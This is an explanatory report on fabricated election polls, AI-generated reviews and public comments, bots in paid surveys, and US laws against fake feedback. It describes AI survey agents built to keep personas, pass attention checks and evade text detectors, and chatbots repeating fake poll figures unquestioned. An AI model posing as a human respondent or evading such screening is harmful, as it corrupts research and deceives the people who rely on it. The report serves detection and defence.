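An exclusion rule works only if the pollster is honest about its method. In August 2026, an unknown firm called Median Strategies published invented polls of the Los Angeles mayoral election, the Nevada governor's race and Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, presenting them as real.

The Los Angeles poll looked ordinary, with a claimed sample of just over 500 respondents and a margin of error of 4.1%, according to Mediaite's *Inside the Fake Polling Firm Delivering Fake Data*. Neither figure is evidence of fieldwork, since anyone can invent a sample size and calculate a margin of error from it. The poll put Mayor Karen Bass about 12 points ahead of her challenger, Nithya Raman, and Bass's campaign shared it on social media as a sign that she was "gaining momentum".

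There was reason to doubt the poll. According to LAist's *A fake poll fooled the LA mayor's campaign*, Bass had a low approval rating, yet the poll showed her winning most voters who had backed a Republican outsider in the primary. Her spokesman said the campaign had reviewed the memo that came with the poll and trusted the poll because several news outlets had covered it. Those outlets had not checked it either.

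Median admitted the fabrication to the *Los Angeles Times* within days and called it a "short-term social experiment". In *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (2026), Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet reported that about 20 accounts on the betting site Polymarket traded thousands of contracts in Bass's favour six minutes after her post. They also reported that the price of a bet on Bass rose from about 63 cents to about 65 on Kalshi, a similar site. Median said that nobody involved had held a position in any such market, and no public evidence shows otherwise.

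Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* reports that Median's Wisconsin poll put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley, who won by half a point. It adds that a 21-year-old recent graduate later told *The Guardian* that he was behind the operation.

The *New York Times*, RealClearPolitics and FiftyPlusOne never listed Median's polls. Median hadn't published basic information such as who ran the firm, and it didn't answer when the *Times* and FiftyPlusOne asked. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, told Peoples and colleagues that her screening could miss a fake pollster that gave plausible answers. Another fake pollster was already giving such answers.

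### Wedgewood Polls

Wedgewood Polls appeared in June 2026. Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, describe how it got past their checks. Wedgewood gave them two names, and they confirmed that one of the two had worked in polling. They also reviewed its methods statement in detail. Experienced pollsters sometimes leave a firm and pay for a few surveys to build a reputation, so nothing seemed unusual.

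The *New York Times* asked how Wedgewood drew its samples, contacted people, weighted the responses and paid for the work, and it received answers. Clement (2026), in *Another fraudulent pollster is out of business*, counts more than a dozen Wedgewood polls on trackers that vet pollsters. The site Decision Desk HQ later removed 17 Wedgewood polls.

On 15 October, Wedgewood gave FiftyPlusOne a raw data file containing each respondent's supposed answers. Radcliffe and colleagues analysed the data and asked for comment five days later. In reply, Wedgewood publicly confessed that it had fabricated nearly all of its polls to see how easily a fake firm could gain attention. It said one poll, in Nebraska, was real.

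Little of the evidence against the data is public. EconoTimes' *Fake Poll Case Raises Questions About U.S. Poll Trackers* (2026) mentions one detail, that all 511 respondent IDs in a Mississippi file had nine digits. This would prove nothing by itself, since many databases use fixed-length IDs. But an investigator can check IDs against the records they supposedly came from, and can't do that with a table of percentages.

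The polls may have damaged at least one campaign. Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, was running in a Democratic primary when Wedgewood published a poll in late June that put her support in single digits. According to her account in *'It's Misinformation'* (Greenwood, 2026), donations "dried up", reporters began calling to ask whether she would quit, and she left the race before the primary. Her campaign might have failed anyway, and nobody can now tell how much the poll contributed.

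### Fake polls in chatbot answers

Wedgewood's figures also reached people who never looked at a polling site. Innovating for the Public Good put common voter questions about 63 races to seven AI and search services. Its *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (2026) reports that 869 of the 151,872 answers collected between 24 July and 20 October quoted a Wedgewood poll.

These were only 0.6% of the answers, but they covered 15 of the 63 races. Microsoft's Copilot accounted for 298 of these answers, ChatGPT for 258, Claude for 147 and Google's Gemini for 13. The group didn't publish how many answers it collected from each service, so these counts can't be read as error rates.

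None of the answers cited Wedgewood's own website. They mostly cited pages that list polls, including 270toWin in 481 answers and FiftyPlusOne in 97. The chatbots did not invent the numbers, which a voter would have seen on the same pages. In the Georgia races, 34 of 122 answers presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest survey and 23 gave its sample size, which probably made the fake poll more convincing. None of the answers that the group reviewed questioned the pollster.

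The data end on the day of the confession, so they don't show how quickly the answers improved after the aggregators removed the polls. Heartland Forward's 88% figure could reach chatbot answers in the same way. It would be harder to remove because it is still in a news story that doesn't mention the simulation.

### Did AI produce the invented polls?

Median and Wedgewood admitted to fabricating poll numbers, but nobody has shown publicly that AI produced them. The firms' published statements didn't explain how they had produced the numbers. AAPOR (2026), the American pollsters' association, condemned Median's polls and said the responses "were simply made up". Axios described the Median case as part of an "AI-enabled flood" of synthetic and fabricated content, but gave no evidence that Median had used AI.

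Faking a poll doesn't require a language model. A person can type percentages into a table in a few minutes, and a spreadsheet can generate 511 rows of random answers to match. Peoples and colleagues recall that in 2010, long before language models could answer surveys, the political blog Daily Kos accused its own pollster, Research 2000, of fraud.

AI could still make such fraud easier, for example by writing a plausible statement of methods or replies to an aggregator's questions. Morris points to the falling barrier to entry in public opinion research. It is also unknown whether Median or Wedgewood used AI in this way, or what their motives were. *How Wedgewood's sham polls fooled the media* (Roth Smith, 2026) reports a widespread suspicion that both wanted to move betting markets, but offers no proof.

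If Wedgewood had asked a model to answer as 511 Mississippi voters, it would still have deceived its readers, but its poll would count as undisclosed simulation instead of invention, and the figures might have contained some information about the race.

### Undisclosed simulation in business

There seem to be no well-documented public cases of a company secretly using simulated customers for an advertising claim, investor pitch, product decision or court survey. Most public examples are ones that companies chose to publicize. Aaru advertises that the consultancy EY asked it to recreate a survey of 3,600 wealthy investors without seeing the results. Aaru took one day, and the median rank correlation with the real survey was 0.90. This test was disclosed and compared simulated answers with human ones, although a correlation doesn't show whether the simulated percentages were right.

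The lack of cases is weak evidence that the practice is rare. Most researchers in the Qualtrics survey had used synthetic responses, so there are many opportunities for such responses to be reported without a label. Simulation might also be useful in political campaigns, but the Democratic pollster John Hagner told Silver Bulletin that anyone using it there was keeping "incredibly quiet".

Internal misuse would be hard for outsiders to detect. A published election poll can be compared with other polls of the same race and, a few weeks later, with the result. The toothpaste firm's 62% stays in a confidential presentation, usually with no second survey to check it against. If the toothpaste sells badly, the firm can blame the price, the advertising or a competitor. If the firm drops the product because of a bad simulated score, nobody will find out how it would have sold.

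People can also drop the label without intending to deceive anyone. An analyst writes "62% of 5,000 synthetic respondents", a manager shortens this to "62% of shoppers" to fit a slide, and the finance team copies the slide into an investor presentation. In Aaru's example report for a grocery chain, the audiences have names such as "Value optimizers" and "Habit loyalists", each with 10,000 agents. Someone who saw a chart labeled only with those names would probably assume they were groups of customers.

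Koh told Fortune (2026) that Aaru's sales pitch to businesses is "Do not trust us", and that he hopes they are sceptical. That is good advice for buyers, who can ask for a test, but it doesn't help an investor who sees only "62% of shoppers" and doesn't know that the figure came from a model.

Simulated or invented responses are more likely to be exposed in an advertising claim or a court survey than in a product decision, because competitors and opposing lawyers have a reason to ask for the underlying records, and product decisions rarely have such opponents.

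Companies have also found a more direct way to influence chatbots' answers. Axios reports that some publish rankings that favour their own products, knowing that chatbots may repeat them. As with Wedgewood's polls, the consumer may get a confident answer with no sign of who produced the ranking.

### Questions to ask about a reported figure

Four questions are useful for any figure about what "people" or "customers" think.

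1. Who answered? A good reply gives the number of people, the population they came from and the dates, such as the 1,001 registered voters whom KAConsulting surveyed between 12 and 16 July. The word "respondents" doesn't settle the matter, because Heartland Forward used it for agents. If the sample mixes people and agents, ask for the people's results separately.

2. How did the pollster recruit them? Ask for the names of outside suppliers, such as the company that provided the panel or sent the text messages, since they can confirm that the work took place. Radcliffe asked Median where it got its list of voters and who had contacted part of the sample, and received no reply. Mark Baldassare, a veteran pollster, advises people in doubt to call the pollster, LAist reports. That might have been enough with Median, but Wedgewood answered questions readily.

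3. What exact wording did they see? In the July poll, the share saying that maternal health needed to improve rose from 77% to 86% after voters read facts about maternal deaths. Both numbers are real answers from the same people, and a headline could use either. For a simulation, the wording includes the full prompt and the persona.

4. Do respondent-level data exist, and has anyone independent examined them? With one row per person, an outsider can recalculate the totals and check whether the answers vary and fit together as real people's do. Having a file isn't proof, since Wedgewood had one too, and a careful forger could make a better one. The rows also need to match the records of whoever supplied the sample.

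## Generated reviews, public comments and survey answers posing as real people

Median and Wedgewood published totals that weren't based on any respondents. Generated opinions can also arrive one at a time, each apparently from a different person, and the recipient adds them up believing they are real. For example, a shopper might read 40 toothpaste reviews, a regulator might count 20,000 emails, or a market researcher might download 1,000 completed questionnaires.

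### Can readers recognise a generated review?

A seller can gain from fake reviews that praise its own product or complain about a competitor's. Shoppers see a star rating, a name, a few sentences and sometimes a badge confirming the purchase.

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell AI-written product reviews from real ones. They studied 1,000 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, which averaged 30 words and often contained misspellings. They then had OpenAI's o1 model write reviews with similar lengths, tone and mistakes, and mixed 25 of these with 25 real ones. A sample of 300 British adults classified these 50 reviews correctly 50.8% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

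People were too suspicious of positive reviews and especially bad at recognising fake negative ones. Language models were no better at telling real reviews from fake ones, and sometimes worse. They tended to accept reviews as real and relied on superficial features such as length, so a shopping site that used a general-purpose chatbot to filter out fake reviews would probably miss many.

All 25 fakes came from one model and one set of prompts, so the exact accuracy could differ with other models or prompts. Software trained for the task may do better. Meng and colleagues describe earlier research in which a trained detector recognised generated reviews well. They also describe studies in which detectors failed on text from unfamiliar models, which could be a problem for shopping sites because they usually don't know which model a fraudster used.

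### How common fake reviews are

There is no good estimate of the share of reviews that language models write. A 2023 study for the UK government, which Meng and colleagues cite, concluded that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake. Most of the fakes were positive. The figure includes reviews that sellers paid people to write, so it is weak evidence of how common AI-written reviews are.

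Trustpilot, a site where customers review companies, reports removing about 6% of reviews as fake. This figure excludes fakes its filters missed and may include some genuine reviews they removed by mistake.

Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, looked for signs of AI use without trying to classify individual reviews. They had 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews and analysed those from 2023 and 2024. Their reasoning had four steps:

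1. OpenAI cut its prices or released new models on known dates.
2. If people use these models to write fake reviews, the reviews should change soon after those dates.
3. The change should appear mainly in unverified reviews, because Trustpilot links verified ones to a confirmed transaction or experience.
4. Subtracting the change in verified reviews removes the effect of anything that influenced both kinds, such as a holiday sale.

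For example, if the share of one-star reviews rises from 30% to 32% among unverified reviews and from 10% to 10.5% among verified ones, the estimated effect is 1.5 percentage points.

In the week after these events, unverified reviews became more negative than verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. These modest changes followed new models rather than price cuts, and were largest for the companies with the fewest and the most reviews. New models also brought short bursts of reviews.

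Lerman and colleagues think companies may be using AI to attack competitors, though they acknowledge that Trustpilot's filters might be better at removing fake praise. Customers with real complaints could also produce this pattern, because a better chatbot makes it easier to write an angry review. Ordinary ChatGPT users get the new models but don't pay the prices OpenAI charges software developers, so they would respond to releases but not to cuts in those prices. Price may not have mattered much to fraudsters either, since generating a short review already cost well under a cent. The study is good evidence that new models changed what people posted, but weaker evidence that the extra reviews were fake.

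The effect on buyers is harder to measure. Reviews influence purchases, and Meng and colleagues cite research suggesting that readers give negative ones more weight. A few fakes can also considerably change the rating of a product with few reviews. If a toothpaste has 40 reviews averaging 4.5 stars, ten fake one-star reviews lower its average to 3.8. With 4,000 reviews, the same ten would lower the average only to 4.49. The UK government has estimated that misleading endorsements and hidden fees cost British consumers over £2.2 billion a year, but this figure doesn't separate fake reviews from fees.

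### The South Coast air-quality vote

A company that opposes a regulation benefits if officials think the public opposes it too. Officials see emails with names on them and often judge public opinion by how many arrive.

In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 to reject two rules on gas heaters. The rules would have charged fees on new gas heaters and set sales targets for electric heat pumps, rising from 30% of heater sales in 2027 to 90% in 2036. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

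Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. According to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished *Los Angeles Times* story, the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign.

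Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, said in a sponsored trade article that the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, at most about 4% of them sent a message. CiviClick's records should show whom it contacted and what each person approved, so they could be used to check his account.

Some of the emails made the district's staff suspicious. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule his own staff had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several others carried different people's names but came from the same CiviClick address. Neither detail proves forgery, since a real supporter can send a badly written form letter, and an advocacy platform can send many people's messages from one address.

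The staff then contacted 172 of the supposed senders to ask whether they had written or authorised the messages. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent their messages and three said they knew nothing about them.

Five replies are too few to show that 60% of the whole campaign's messages were unauthorised, even though three out of five is 60%. If the five were a random sample of the senders, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 15% to 95%. They may not have been typical, because the other 167 people never answered. The unauthorised share of the 172 messages could be anywhere from 2%, if all 167 had sent theirs, to 99%, if none had. The check still suggests that some people's names appeared without their knowledge, unless those three had forgotten approving a message.

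A campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, reached four more people on the list, and all four said they hadn't sent the emails, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a copy of a *Fast Company* article. People who had opposed the rules may have been less willing to talk to him, so these answers can't be used to estimate what share of the people on the list hadn't sent the emails either.

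Clevinger denies that CiviClick used AI in this campaign, and the company denies sending any email without consent. CiviClick says its AI tools help real people personalise their comments. For example, someone might answer a question about how a tax increase would affect their budget, and the software would write an email from the answer. The software also predicts who is likely to respond to a campaign.

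Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district did not conclude that AI had written the comments. GovTech's headline calls them AI-generated, but the story says it isn't clear how the campaign used AI. Consent matters more than who wrote the words. An AI-written email expresses a resident's opinion if the resident read and approved it, but a comment submitted under someone's name without permission does not, even if a human wrote all of it.

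It is also unclear whether the emails changed the result. People inside the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But Klink pointed out that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules, and the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles had threatened legal action over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the board meeting, some opposing the rules and others supporting them. One switched vote would have made the result a tie, so the emails could have mattered even if they persuaded few members.

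Twenty-two state and local officials have asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and a similar one in the Bay Area, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. ("Astroturf" means a paid campaign that imitates a grassroots one.) No formal investigation had begun by mid-March 2026, and none seems to have been announced since. The district has considered contacting senders more aggressively and requiring proof that a human submitted each comment.

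### Other disputed comment campaigns

The Bay Area campaign also concerned rules on gas appliances. A group set up by the Bay Area Council, a business organisation, used a platform called Speak4 to email members of the regional air board. The *San Francisco Chronicle* found at least ten people who said they had never sent the emails under their names.

*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) later reported that at least 85 of the letters had come from a software company that uses AI. That figure counts letters sent through the company, not confirmed forgeries. In spring 2026, the air district's staff recommended delaying the water-heater rule by a year. Lobbying records show that Chevron gave the council about $150,000 that spring, but the council did not say what the money was for. The emails the *Chronicle* investigated dated from 2025, so the donation is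 not evidence that Chevron paid for them.

In North Carolina, CiviClick helped produce emails in favour of a gas pipeline. When two county commissioners replied to messages they thought were from constituents, the supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. As in California, this shows a problem with particular messages but not how many others had the same problem.

Ohio officials have faced a similar problem, though with no clear link to AI. Kowalski (2026), in *Are Faked Public Comments About To Tank An Ohio Solar Farm?*, reports that a solar developer found at least 34 comments on its proposed farm from people who apparently gave false names or lied about living in the county. The developer had an interest in discrediting its opponents, but a county could check names and addresses independently. The state's energy board denied the permit because of local opposition,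 although the project met all other legal requirements, according to Kowalski's *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*. Regulators had still done little about apparently fake comments by August, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

The largest known case predates modern chatbots. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. About 18 million were fake. One college student submitted millions of them. Broadband companies hired marketing firms that together sent more than 8 million, often under the names of real people, some of them dead, according to Brookings' *Democratizing and technocratizing the notice and comment process*. New York's attorney general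 later fined several of the firms.

Many of those comments repeated the same text, which made them easier to find. Even early language models could avoid this repetition. Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020) describes an experiment in which a researcher named Weiss submitted generated comments to a federal website. The site blocked one of the internet addresses he used, but comments from the others still went through. Weiss concluded that people could not distinguish the generated comments from genuine ones by reading them.

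The harm fake comments do depends on how officials use public comments. Brookings explains that Congress never made clear whether federal agencies should treat comments as a measure of public opinion or only look through them for relevant information. An agency looking for information could read an argument once and ignore the copies. This would make volume less effective, but it would not protect the agency from invented evidence, such as a false account of a family that can't afford a new heater.

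### Why paid surveys attract automated answers

People who submit fake answers to paid surveys usually want the reward and may not care about the results. The client sees a completed questionnaire that looks like any other.

The financial incentive to answer surveys with AI depends on how a panel recruits. In an example from Pew Research Center, someone running five AI bots that each complete 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey would make $30,000 a month. On Pew's own panel, each member has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and receives an average of $11 per survey, so using AI to answer them would bring in about $22 a month.

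For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Dartmouth political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI survey respondent that kept to an assigned persona and passed 99.8% of the attention checks he gave it. He calculated that between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election.

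These numbers are small because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a one-point lead is about 15 people, so 16 fake supporters of the trailing candidate would reverse it. A lead that small is well within the poll's margin of error, so the reversal is less alarming than it sounds. Inventing a clear lead would take many more fake respondents.

Fake answers distort estimates of uncommon behaviour more than estimates of common behaviour. Suppose 1% of shoppers have used a prescription toothpaste, and 5% of the sample consists of bots that always answer "yes". The survey result will be about 6%. If the true share were 50%, the same bots would raise the result only to 52.5%.

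Westwood showed what an AI respondent can do, but not how many are already taking surveys. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) cites a published reply that questions the evidence that the contamination is real and substantial. The amount probably varies considerably between panels, so a low figure for one panel would not mean that another panel's is low.

Careless cheating is fairly easy to catch. In experiments reported in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), AI agents that could operate a web browser often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. The researchers recommend asking respondents directly about AI use, telling them not to use it, recording keystrokes and including open-ended attention checks. These steps should also discourage people who are only tempted to paste in a chatbot's answer, but are less likely to stop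 someone who has set up an agent to behave like a person.

In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) took three surveys that real people had answered and had several models answer them too, using methods that ranged from simply generating a reply to acting as a complete respondent with a persona. Existing text detectors easily caught the simple replies but did little better than chance against the persona-based agents.

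The agents still left traces in their behaviour across a whole survey. Combining several of these traces gave an AUROC 0.14 higher than that of the best existing detector. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen AI response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Better prompting could hide individual traces, so a method that works on today's agents will need regular retesting.

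### Pew's test of three screening methods

*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports a Pew test of three ways to remove respondents who make no effort to answer truthfully. The test used a survey of 11,114 American adults from an online marketplace where people sign themselves up.

- **Trap questions** asked about things that almost nobody could truthfully claim. For example, 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had invented.
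- **Automated prescreening** used a commercial system from CloudResearch, which also supplied the sample. It asked a few questions designed to expose inattention and checked each respondent's device and location.
- **Voter-file matching** asked for a name and address and kept only the people it could find in a national database of registered voters.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
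|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average advantage of an answer listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Kamala Harris's lead over Donald Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

An honest respondent would almost never say "yes" to ten of the 15 questions, because many of them were about uncommon characteristics. The order of the answers shouldn't affect what an attentive respondent chooses. By both measures, trap questions and prescreening improved the data, and voter-file matching made it worse.

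Matching respondents to voters failed because it mostly removed honest people. Just over half the sample declined to give a name and address, and only 3% of them showed the pattern of excessive "yes" answers, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also supplied details that matched a real voter, possibly not themselves, so a check that looks strict can favour people who are willing to lie.

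Prescreening removed more than two and a half times as many respondents as the trap questions did, but the remaining data were of similar quality. Many of the people it rejected were therefore probably answering honestly, although Pew could not directly count these false positives.

All three screening methods made the survey's estimate of the election result less accurate. Trump won by about 2 points, and the unscreened survey showed a tie. Harris's supporters were overrepresented among the honest respondents, while bogus respondents disproportionately said they had voted for Trump. Screening removed the second error, which had largely offset the first. In an earlier Pew study about the 2020 election, respondents who also answered "yes" excessively favoured Joe Biden, so such respondents may tend to name the winner.

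The test dates from November 2024, and Pew classified only 1% of the written answers as probably AI-generated. Those were easy to spot, and Pew may have missed subtler ones. The results therefore mostly concern simple bots and people rushing through surveys. A capable model would deny having visited the space station. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) cites separate research showing that software can answer attention checks automatically. The success of trap questions in 2024 is not evidence that they would stop an AI respondent now.

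### When the human benchmark contains AI answers

If some answers in a human survey were generated by AI, checking a synthetic sample against that survey is partly circular, because it compares AI output with other AI output.

In the earlier example of 200 shoppers and their digital twins, the real figure was 48% and the twins' was 60%. Suppose the 200 came from an online panel and AI wrote 20% of their answers. If those answers also average 60%, the "human" result will be

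0.8 × 48% + 0.2 × 60% = 50.4%.

The simulation now appears to be 9.6 points too high instead of 12. More generally, if a share *c* of the benchmark comes from AI that gives the same average answer as the simulation,

apparent error = (1 − *c*) × real error.

The simulation looks better as the benchmark gets worse. If AI wrote every answer in the benchmark, the simulation would appear perfect.

Calibration carries the benchmark's error into the final estimate. With clean human data, prediction-powered inference corrected the firm's 62% to 50%. With the contaminated benchmark, the same calculation gives 62% + (50.4% − 60%) = 52.4%. A larger sample from the same panel would make this estimate look more precise without correcting the error.

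Mercer's colleagues at Pew and other pollsters can look for odd answers when they screen for bogus ones, but an AI answer that resembles the firm's simulation will look like confirmation. Fraudsters' answers could make the simulation seem more accurate even if they come from a different model, because different companies' models tend to err in the same direction, as Bang and colleagues found. These answers could also hide the simulation's variance compression by making the supposedly human answers more uniform.

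The size of this effect depends on *c*, which is unknown for most panels. At the 1% that Pew classified as probable AI in 2024, the apparent error in the example would fall only from 12 points to 11.9. At 20%, the drop would be large enough to change a firm's decision to trust its simulation. There is no public evidence that contamination on that scale has distorted a major test of synthetic respondents.

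Survey answers collected before chatbots became common are almost certainly human, but published ones may be in a model's training data. Unpublished answers from that period avoid this problem too, though opinions may have changed since. For a new product, the safest benchmark is a new survey of people whom the researchers recruited themselves.

### Comparing the defences

The four main defences check different things, and only text detection relies entirely on the words.

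| Defence | What it can confirm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Contacting the named sender | The person sent or approved the message | Anyone who doesn't reply |
| Verified purchase | The reviewer had a real transaction | Paid or dishonest reviews from real buyers |
| Recruitment by random address | Nobody could join the panel in bulk | Members who let AI answer for them |
| Text detection | The wording resembles a model's | Generated text that imitates people well |

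Contacting the sender gives the most direct evidence, and the North Carolina commissioners needed only to reply to the emails they received. But this method reveals little when few people respond, as with the South Coast district's 172 enquiries. An agency could ask every sender to confirm a comment when it arrives, before they have time to forget it. This would stop someone from using a stranger's real email address, but not from creating new addresses.

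US federal agencies don't have to verify commenters' identities, and better software for analysing comments can't help if the comments are counterfeit. An article published by O'Reilly makes both points, but it also treats the South Coast emails as fabricated, which has not been proven.

Stricter identity checks can make it harder to comment online for people who can't attend a meeting because of a disability, a child or a night shift. Experts interviewed by Planning Magazine suggest asking for something simple, such as a ZIP code, because more intrusive questions could discourage residents. A ZIP code helps sort local comments from distant ones, but it does little to prevent fraud because anyone can look one up.

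Meng and colleagues recommend purchase verification for reviews, since neither people nor language models could recognise the fakes. Verification makes each fake more expensive because a competitor would have to buy a product before posting a fake review of it. It also excludes honest customers who bought the product elsewhere, so a site might show unverified reviews but leave them out of the average rating.

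Random recruitment by address is the best protection for surveys because a fraudster can't choose to join, but it is slow and expensive. A firm that can't afford a large random sample could use a small one to benchmark its simulation.

Text detection is the cheapest defence, but when fakes are rare it can flag more genuine comments than generated ones. Suppose a detector catches 80% of generated comments and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If 100 of 1,000 comments are generated, it flags 80 generated comments and 45 genuine ones, so 36% of the flagged comments are genuine. If only 10 are generated, it flags 8 generated comments and about 50 genuine ones, so 86% of the flagged comments are genuine.

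Even when a detector correctly flags a comment as containing AI-generated text, the comment isn't necessarily fake, because the sender may have asked a chatbot to tidy up a sincere complaint. An agency that deleted every flagged comment would silence some of the people it was trying to protect. It would do better to use the detector to decide which senders to contact first.

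## Disclosure rules and laws against fake feedback

The generated answers behind the toothpaste firm's 62% could be used in three ways. A research vendor could sell them to the firm and say that they are simulated. The firm could advertise them with the words "customers say". Or a marketing agency could post the comments on a shopping site under invented names. The main laws each target a particular act rather than simulated opinion as such, so they treat these cases very differently.

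| Rule | Disclosed simulation sold to a client | Simulation advertised as "customers say" | Generated reviews under invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, UK and EU fake-review laws | Not covered | Covered if it looks like a testimonial or review | Banned |
| General advertising law | Covers only false claims about the simulation | Unlawful without real customers' answers | Unlawful |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Model's provider must mark the text | Same | Same |
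| California's SB 1159 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered only if sent to a government agency |
| Research industry codes | Allowed | Forbidden to members | Forbidden to members |

### The US rule on reviews and testimonials

The *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (16 CFR Part 465), issued by the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took full effect on 21 October 2024. It bans businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews or testimonials that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. A review attributed to an invented customer misrepresents all three, whether a language model or an employee wrote it.

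The rule, reproduced in the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), sets no knowledge requirement for writing, creating or selling fake reviews. But a business that buys reviews of its own products, or spreads testimonials about them, breaks the rule only if it knew or should have known they were fake. For example, a toothpaste maker that has sold 50 tubes and receives 200 reviews from an agency should have known that some were fake. This part of the rule exempts sites that only host reviews and firms that only invite all their buyers to post one.

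The FTC can ask a court for up to $53,088 per violation, so 200 fake reviews could in theory cost a company $10.6 million. The FTC must also show that the company knew, or should have realised from the circumstances, that the rule prohibited its conduct, which is much easier if the company has received a warning letter. Courts also consider culpability and ability to pay, as Mondaq's *Show Me the Money* explains, so the actual penalty is usually far lower.

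It is less clear whether the rule covers the "customers say" advertisement. The rule defines a consumer testimonial as a promotional message that people are likely to take as the view of a consumer who has bought, used or otherwise had experience with the product. A generated comment printed beside a name fits this definition. "62% of shoppers would buy it" probably doesn't, because shoppers who have only seen a concept have no experience with the toothpaste. "Nine in ten users love the taste" is harder to classify.

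The rule also bans paying for reviews that express a particular sentiment and buying fake signs of social media influence, including comments from bots. A firm that knowingly filled its Instagram page with comments from synthetic shoppers to look popular could therefore break the rule even if none of the comments was a review.

### Enforcement up to late 2026

The FTC was slow to use its new powers. According to National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026), the only significant activity before April 2026 was sending warning letters to ten unnamed companies.

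The first case was against TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. The FTC alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews in customers' names, and that fake profiles run by bots had posted software-generated comments on the company's Facebook and Instagram pages. The FTC later finalised a $4 million judgment, of which TruHeight and its two owners had to pay only $750,000 because they could not afford the rest.

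In May 2026, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly advertised local repair businesses that didn't exist. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* reports that the owner, employees and relatives allegedly wrote five-star reviews, added photographs of real people and bought more reviews from others. The complaint seeks civil penalties under the Consumer Reviews Rule.

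Larger cases about other conduct have also included claims about reviews. In October, a court temporarily halted a company that sold help to victims of sexual blackmail, after the FTC accused it of making false promises and using deceptive review practices, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026). In November, the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims, including that it suppressed negative reviews, Newsroom America reports.

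TruHeight's bots are the closest of these to synthetic respondents, but an earlier case is more relevant to purchase intent. Courthouse News reports that the FTC accused Sitejabber, an AI-enabled review platform, of inflating its clients' ratings with reviews collected at the time of purchase, from people who hadn't yet used the product. The FTC considered those ratings misleading even though they came from real customers. A generated product rating isn't based on use of the product either, and it doesn't come from a real customer.

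### Rytr and liability for a tool

Rytr sells an AI writing service that once included a tool for generating reviews and testimonials. In September 2024, the FTC accused the company of an unfair practice and of giving others the means to deceive consumers, but not of posting any reviews itself.

The FTC based its case for liability on both the tool's output and its use. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and the FTC called fake reviews the tool's "likely only use", according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. The complaint also alleged that the tool often added specific and important details unrelated to the user's input, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. For example, a customer who typed a few words about a toothpaste might get back a story about sensitive gums.

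Rytr settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in December 2024 and accepted a ban on offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials. Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman. After President Trump's AI Action Plan required the FTC to review orders that burdened AI innovation, the FTC cancelled the ban in December 2025 with Rytr's consent.

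The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives the argument against liability. Courts and the FTC have held suppliers responsible for others' deception in at least three situations:

- The supplier provides deceptive marketing material.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

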